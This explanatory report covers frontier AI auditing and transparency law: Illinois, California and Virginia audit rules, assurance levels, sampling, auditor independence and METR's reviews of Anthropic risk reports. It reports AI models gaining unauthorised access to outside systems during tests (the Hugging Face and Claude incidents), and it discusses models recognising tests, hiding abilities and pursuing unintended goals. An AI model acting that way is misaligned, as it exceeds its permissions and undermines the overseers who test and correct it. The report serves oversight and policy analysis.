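Security is a better reason for secrecy, though it often applies only temporarily. Publishing a way around a filter is dangerous while the method still works, but much less so once the company has fixed the flaw. Test questions about weapons, however, may have to stay secret permanently.

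Selective reporting is harder to control, because a company can mislead readers without redacting anything. It can run ten tests and describe only the three most reassuring ones at length. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a reader who doesn't know about the other seven tests has no reason to suspect that the company's statement is misleading. Past reporting is not encouraging, since Reuel and colleagues found that most published benchmark results leave out details needed to repeat the test. The EU Code addresses selective reporting better than the state laws do, because the AI Office must receive all the relevant results.

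Singer and colleagues defend California's approach as "trust but verify". They argue that SB 53 lets AI companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules and reduce the risk of locking in bad rules too early.

Verification under SB 53 is still weak. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act largely supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act does not let it inspect a developer's records or order a test. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs stronger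 evaluation capacity and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the subject. The report discloses these moves. They do not refute its argument, but they illustrate how few experts on frontier AI are independent of both the companies and the agencies overseeing them.

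Singer and colleagues also warn about AI systems that fully automate AI research and improve their successors. Disclosure tied to release would work poorly here, because a developer could use one unreleased model to build the next without publishing a transparency report on either. In California, the state's main routine source of evidence would then be the confidential summaries of internal risk, which the company writes itself.

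## What an independent audit examines and how much it can establish

Developers write nearly all the evidence described so far, from safety frameworks to incident reports. In an audit, an outsider checks some of it. The audit's value depends on which question the auditor set out to answer and how much the auditor could see.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can assess compliance, meaning whether a company did what the law or its own framework requires, or adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough to keep the risk acceptable. In the hacking case described earlier, novices using the model solved 11 exercises and the developer's limit was 15. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the exercises, that novices solved 11, and that nobody moved the limit after seeing the score. An adequacy auditor would ask whether 15 was a sensible limit and whether the exercises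 resemble an attack on a real power grid.

A company can pass one audit and fail the other. A developer that sets its limit at 39 out of 40 exercises will almost always comply. A developer with strict rules may break one because an engineer skipped a test, and still be the safer company.

Compliance is usually easier to audit because the company or the law has already supplied the criteria, but it can still take judgment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, covers the models that Anthropic had in July 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it is a compliance question, but METR's reviewers could not settle it even with extensive private data.

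In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. This finding does not establish that the risk was high, and a company could receive it even after following every rule in its framework.

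The main difficulty with adequacy audits is the lack of agreed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Companies seldom make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is weaker for compliance audits, and for security, where an auditor can at least ask which attackers a system should stop. For loss of control, an adequacy audit is closer to an expert's second opinion, so readers need to see the expert's reasons as well as the conclusion.

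### The Illinois audit duty

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer if that is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long-established standards of this kind, but auditors of frontier AI do not.

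The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, but the auditor would still examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the company must describe this in its framework and follow it. However, the audit clause does not clearly require the auditor to check whether the company reported an actual incident within 72 hours. This may be an oversight, since the clause on accepting federal rules in place of the state's describes audits that do cover incident reporting.

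The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act does not mention staff interviews or tests on the model. An auditor could argue that test logs are materials, but a developer might refuse a request to use the model itself. An auditor can read the logs to catch a published score that does not match them, but altered logs are much harder to catch without rerunning the test.

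**Internal controls** are the checks that a company builds into its own work, such as requiring a second person to approve a release. The auditor must assess them in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough authority. If the framework allows a safety director to block a release, the auditor should find out whether the director has ever done so, whether anyone overruled the decision, and whether the director saw the test results before the company announced a launch date.

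A control can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a kind of automatic filter. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An auditor who only read the company's policies would probably have missed such a gap, but one who tested the live filter on several dates might have found it.

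In the report, the auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The audit clause does not define either term. If a developer promised outside testing for all 12 of its releases in a year and skipped it once, an auditor might call that substantial compliance, even if the missing test was for the most dangerous model. Readers therefore need to examine the deviations as well as the overall verdict. The auditor must also describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The account of methods is especially useful because it shows whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

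Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer chooses the redactions, within the act's limits, and is responsible for the summary, so readers should start with the auditor's own text in the redacted copy. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, so that it is available for any later investigation or lawsuit.

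The act does not say how quickly the auditor must finish. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that month will have almost no record of compliance to examine. Reports may not be very informative until 2029.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both report that a developer complied. One may have read the company's documents for a week, while the other spent months questioning staff and repeating tests. Miles Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) to make this difference visible.

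| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
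| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |

Auditors can rule out serious deception only at AAL-4. At lower levels they may still catch a company lying, for example if an employee contradicts a document, but a clean report does not rule out deception. Suppose a company deletes its one alarming test run before handing over the logs. The remaining logs are genuine and consistent with each other, so an auditor who relies on them has no reason to suspect that a run is missing.

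To find a run that the company did not disclose, an auditor would need a record that the company could not easily edit. The auditor might compare the computing power that the company used with the amount used by its disclosed runs, and ask about any large difference. Under the proposal, the information that auditors should see includes records of how a company allocates its computing power. Even then, an auditor might not notice that a short test was missing, because it uses so little computing power.

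An assurance level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An audit with a high assurance level may conclude that the company is taking unacceptable risks, so a reader needs to know both the level and the conclusion.

Illinois does not require auditors to state an assurance level. Its access clause could support more than an AAL-1 audit, since the auditor must see unredacted documents and assess controls across the company. Whether audits reach AAL-2 in practice will depend on how much auditors ask for and how much developers resist. The state's audits will also cover fewer kinds of harm than the proposed audits, which would include ordinary failures that harm users, theft of user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

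### Auditing too small a part of the company

An auditor can test one thing thoroughly and then draw a conclusion about something larger. Brundage and his co-authors call this an "abstraction error", in which the auditor treats a partial or simplified picture as enough to judge the whole system or company.

Suppose a developer sells a consumer chatbot and a coding agent, and its engineers use a newer, unreleased model. The auditor tests the chatbot, which has the strictest filters, and correctly finds that it refuses every dangerous request. That finding is not evidence about the coding agent, which can run programs, or about the newer model. A company that chooses what the auditor tests has a reason to offer the product most likely to pass.

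An auditor can make the same mistake within a single product by testing the model alone and missing the danger in its connection to customers' email, or by testing the software and ignoring who can enter the data centre. Tests can also miss bad management. If executives routinely overrule the safety team, good test results for the current model are weak evidence about the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, because risk comes from how they interact.

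Several incidents in 2026 support this advice. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so even the best possible audit of ChatGPT would not have covered them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

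Outside reviewers have begun to examine how developers use AI internally, as well as the products they release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The Illinois act also brings internal use into the audit, since a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. But the developer writes the framework, so a narrow one could leave parts of the company outside the auditor's main criteria.

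### How many results an auditor has to repeat

Few auditors have time to repeat every test a company has run, so they normally check a sample. A small sample can easily miss a few false results.

Suppose a developer reports 100 internal evaluations and has misreported five of them. An auditor picks 10 at random and repeats them. The chance that all 10 come from the 95 honest results is:

(95 × 94 × ... × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × ... × 91) ≈ 0.58

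The auditor therefore has a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. To bring that below 5%, the auditor has to repeat 45 of the 100 evaluations. The 3/n rule for test samples suggests about 60, but fewer are needed here because the auditor never picks the same evaluation twice and so uses up a large part of a short list.

| Evaluations repeated, out of 100 | Chance of missing all five misreported results |
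|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 45 | 4.6% |

These figures assume that repeating a misreported evaluation always exposes it. Model outputs vary, so an auditor has to allow for a second score that differs slightly from an honest first one. If a repeat exposed a false result only 80% of the time, an auditor who repeated 45 evaluations would still have about a 10% chance of missing every false result.

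An auditor can do better by concentrating on the results that mattered most. Suppose 20 of the 100 evaluations decided whether the company could release its model, and all five false results are among them. Repeating nine of those 20, chosen at random, would leave a 3% chance of missing every false result. But the company may have misreported a result the auditor thought unimportant, so a sensible plan would also include some of the other 80 evaluations.

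Some evaluations are harder to repeat than others. Repeating 45 automated tests may take little more than computing time, whereas repeating one study with novice hackers means recruiting new volunteers. For the harder ones, the auditor may have to settle for checking the original records. Neither repeating evaluations nor checking records would show whether the company chose the right evaluations, so an auditor could confirm all 100 scores and learn nothing about a danger that no evaluation measured.

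A random sample also cannot represent records missing from the list it is drawn from. When Anthropic searched for incidents like those described above, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. An auditor who sampled only the original set could not have found that incident, however large the sample.

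Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar or greater severity. The company discovered the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, so outside scrutiny can help even when the outsider finds nothing. But an auditor should not count on a company to find its own omissions. Before drawing a sample, the auditor should compare the company's list with separate records, such as server logs or invoices from testing firms.

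### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review illustrates what outsiders can learn from a company's private argument without checking all the records behind it. The argument concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

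Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims, structured much like a safety case. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The assessment covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2.

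In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

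The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended goals. A model's goals matter less if it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that reassurance no longer holds when the company builds a more capable one.

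In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. A reassuring result, like a failed red-teaming campaign, is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too.

Such methods can fail when models recognise that they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) questioned part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. Anthropic's August report lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

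The private version of the report also contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had not inspected the monitoring system, so it had to take these examples as Anthropic presented them.

METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but thought the evidence for it was weak, so its review should not be treated as a pass. A company could truthfully advertise that an independent reviewer "agreed that the risk was low", but this would not tell customers most of what the reviewer had found.

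### More access and less publication

METR has had wider access at other times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

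METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for this deeper assessment. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone worried about a race between developers. But readers had to take more on trust in the longer November assessment than in METR's short October review, where they could see all of its reasoning.

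METR's terms reduced this problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Illinois requires developers to explain their redactions but does not require the auditor to mark which findings depend on the missing text.

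The assessment also shows how an accurate public statement can omit useful information. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than double. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A compliance auditor looking only for false statements might not have objected to the original wording.

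### When a finding expires

An audit describes a company at a particular time, and AI companies change their models and settings often. Brundage and his co-authors warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as lapsed when any of those assumptions stops being true.

These are examples of findings that an auditor might make about the developer in the hacking case, with changes that would end them.

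| Finding | Change that would end it |
|---|---|
| Novices using the model solve 11 of 40 exercises | A new version of the model, or a better agent program |
| The filter blocks 99% of a set of dangerous requests | New filter settings, or a product that runs without the filter |
| The weights are stored on 60 registered devices | A new data centre |
| The safety director can block a release | A reorganisation that takes away this power |

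Some audit findings stay valid longer than others. If the developer updates its model, the finding about the safety director may still hold, but the test score needs checking again. A single overall verdict on the company makes it hard to tell which findings are still valid.

METR's October review appeared 97 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. METR's agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so a reader could not assume that it extended to a more capable successor.

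The yearly cycle in Illinois may leave even longer gaps. Suppose an auditor finishes examining a company on 1 June 2028 and delivers the report on 1 July, and the company publishes it on 31 July. If the next report follows the same timetable, the latest public findings will be almost 14 months old just before it appears. A company could replace its main model several times in that period.

Repeating the whole audit after every update would be wasteful. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change at any time. This monitoring is especially important for expiry dates to work, because an auditor who left in June will not know about a filter change in August unless the company or a monitoring system reports it.

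## Who may audit and who checks the auditors

Under the Illinois act, the developer picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that finds serious problems may lose a customer, and it has few other potential customers because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most obvious pressure on auditors but not the pressure to keep the client. Suppose a firm charges a developer $2 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewal each year if it keeps writing clean reports. It can expect about $18 million in future fees. If one critical report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 50%, writing it would reduce those expected fees to $10 million, a loss of $8 million, even though this year's fee is the same either way.

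Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But Andersen approved the books despite that risk. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The risk may also be smaller for an AI auditor, because a bankruptcy exposes false accounts, while a badly audited model may go years without causing a disaster.

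An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage over evaluators, who may not be invited back after a harsh report.

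*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties do not show that METR softened its findings, and its October review was quite critical of Anthropic. The ties would matter more if a law gave weight to METR's conclusions.

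### Ways to make auditors more independent

| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on financial ties** | Neither side may own a stake in the other | Friendships, job hopes and repeat business |
| **Fees that do not depend on results** | The auditor earns the same whatever it finds | The company can hire someone else next year |
| **Assignment by a regulator** | The regulator picks the auditor, perhaps at random from an approved list | The regulator must know who belongs on the list |
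| **Pooled funding** | Companies pay into a fund, and the fund pays the auditors | Companies may lobby to keep the fund small |
| **Cooling-off periods** | People must wait before moving between auditor and company | The pool of available experts shrinks |
| **Inspection of auditors** | A public body rechecks some of their work | The inspectors need expertise and access too |

The best evidence for assigning auditors and pooling their funding comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

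For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about loss of control, so the result applies best to the parts of an AI audit that someone can repeat, such as a test score or a register of model weights. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than an appeal to auditors' professionalism.

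After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its money comes mainly from mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers, so a company cannot punish an inspector by withholding payment.

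In 2024 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 39% of the financial audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these firms had settled standards and knew they might be inspected, and it would be surprising if AI auditors did better without either.

### What Illinois, California and Virginia require

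Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but only Illinois requires anyone to have an audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it does** | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers | Lets auditors apply for state recognition | Requires auditors to register | Orders a study |
| **Main date** | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Study due by 1 November 2026 |
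| **Payment by the audited company** | Allowed, if not tied to results | Allowed at market rates, if not tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed | No rule |
| **Limits on changing jobs** | None | None specified | Some | No rule |
| **Check on auditors** | No dedicated body | The state can suspend or end recognition | The state may investigate complaints | None yet |

The Illinois General Assembly bars an audit if either the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The state does not test or license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor qualifies.

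The act does not define "financial interest". A strict reading might disqualify an accounting firm whose pension fund holds shares in Google's parent company. The rule also covers only interests in the audited company, so it would not stop a shareholder of one developer from auditing that developer's main rival. Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

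The act's main civil penalty applies to developers. A developer that skips its audit can be fined, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does the work badly.

**SB 813** creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives oversight to California's existing Government Operations Agency, not to the new state commission that some summaries still describe. On 24 August, BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and of provisions for the state to develop minimum safety standards. The governor signed the bill on 9 September.

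By 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and decide how to suspend an organisation for failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading statements or weak cybersecurity. Each recognised organisation must later report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. Those reports could help outsiders notice, for instance, that an auditor had started getting most of its money from one developer.

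The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers may be assessed under the criteria they help to write. BSA thinks the whole scheme is premature.

No developer has to use a recognised organisation. An earlier proposal would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but the final act does not, so developers have less reason to take part.

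Under **AB 1405**, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably count, though SB 53 does not require one. An audit done only to satisfy Illinois law probably would not count.

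Auditors register by submitting their credentials, a description of their methods and the standards they apply. They do not have to pass an examination, so registration is not a licence. The state publishes what they submit with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Their audit reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, but the reports go to the audited company, and the act does not require it to publish them.

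The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter rules on independence than Illinois does. An auditor may not check its own work, such as a safety control it designed for the company. The act also bans any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, which could include shares in one of the company's rivals.

The rules restrict moves from developers to audit firms more than moves the other way. If an engineer runs a developer's hacking tests until March 2029 and then joins an audit firm, the firm may not assign her to audit those tests until March 2030. But an auditor may negotiate for a job with the developer as soon as she stops taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the rules would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months afterwards, which would have done much more to stop the hope of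 a job offer from influencing an audit.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This spares them a second, overlapping set of rules, and accountants have long experience of managing conflicts of interest. Following those standards does not show that a particular accountant can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the act, it must refer the case to the accountancy board.

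California's oversight of auditors relies on complaints. The agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the registry. Employees of audit firms have some protection if they report their employer. But the act does not provide for routine inspections, and the audited company, which is best placed to complain, has little reason to report an auditor that overlooks a problem. The scheme is modest, but the agency estimated that a 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

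Virginia's HB 797, as introduced, would have let verification organisations apply to the state IT agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only requires a legislative commission to study the idea, including whether there are measurable ways to determine levels of risk. The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process worked as intended.

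### The White House accord

At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire auditors. In September they signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to dates for carrying it out.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

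Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December and still receive no report in 2027. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would check.

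The accord could still help companies prepare for mandatory audits. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and a company that starts now can find out which records are missing. But hiring an auditor provides very little evidence until the companies say what their auditors will examine and publish.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

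The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the hiring software. The 373 employers without a published audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt because a person made the final choice. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

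The city's checks also found little. New York's State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. Job applicants seldom know what software rejected them, which makes it hard for them to complain. This is a bad sign for AB 1405, which also relies on complaints, because the public will know even less about how an auditor examined a frontier model.

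*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors. Practitioners disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors had taken on. The law did not clearly define an independent auditor or the tools it covered, so auditors and their customers largely settled these questions themselves.

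Illinois avoids some of these mistakes. It uses computing power and revenue to determine who needs an audit, which leaves companies much less room to exempt themselves, and it gives auditors a legal right to materials. But it relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI, so it has a gap similar to New York's.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay for the audits themselves.

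The act's rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot have sold the platform related services other than auditing in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. However, the platform still chooses the auditor, who may worry about being reappointed during those ten years.

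The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. Their duties began that August, and their first audit reports became public about 15 months later, around the end of November 2024. New York's experience suggests that many companies may publish nothing if they can decide for themselves whether the law applies. In the EU, the Commission publicly names the services that need an audit, so a missing report is obvious.

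A published report can still be hard to interpret. The act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children's health. An auditor has to turn those words into testable criteria, and two auditors may choose different ones. If one platform receives a positive opinion and another a negative one, the difference may therefore be partly due to the auditors. Anyone who audits a vague AI safety framework will face the same problem.

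The Commission still conducts its own investigations alongside the audits. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, almost a year before X's first audit report became public.

The European Commission pays for its supervision of the largest platforms with pooled yearly fees of up to 0.05% of each platform's worldwide net income. If auditors were paid from a similar pool, their income would no longer depend on platforms choosing them.

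### Too few auditors

Rules on independence help only if qualified people are available. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a strict scheme. One such scheme, proposed in Massachusetts, would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question developers. Training new auditors may take longer than many supporters realise.

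The number of firms selling AI assurance overstates how many are qualified to audit AI safety and security. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country, but only 84 specialised in it. A company that checks recruitment software for bias may have nobody who can test whether a frontier model is deliberately underperforming.

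If ten developers each need an annual audit that takes 15 specialists four months, the audits require 50 person-years of work a year. That is small by the standards of accounting, but the same specialists could work for the developers, probably for much more money. A one-year cooling-off period makes the shortage worse, but it is still worth having because it can be limited to a person's former employer. An engineer from one company could then audit another if she has sold her shares.

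More staff would not solve the whole problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. A newly trained auditor may learn methods that are already out of date.

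### Private auditors or government evaluators

Governments could do more of the auditing themselves. For some risks, they have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no private firm can match. The federal testing centre also has practical experience.

Government evaluators do not depend on developers' fees, but they still face pressure. A new president can change their priorities, as Trump did at the federal centre. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that delays one of their models. The government may also be a large customer of the company it evaluates.

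Private evaluators face a different kind of political pressure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too harsh, just as hope of a job might make one too lenient. Several evaluators with different backers would help, since readers could compare their findings.

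Neither kind of evaluator automatically gets enough access. Much federal testing depends on developers' cooperation, as do private reviews not covered by a law like Illinois's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is an evaluator and has taken steps towards this role, but its point about timing is sound.

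Embedding evaluators in a company creates its own conflict of interest, because people who share an office for months tend to become friends. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. A law could address both problems by guaranteeing evaluators access for a set term and requiring them to move to another company when it ends.

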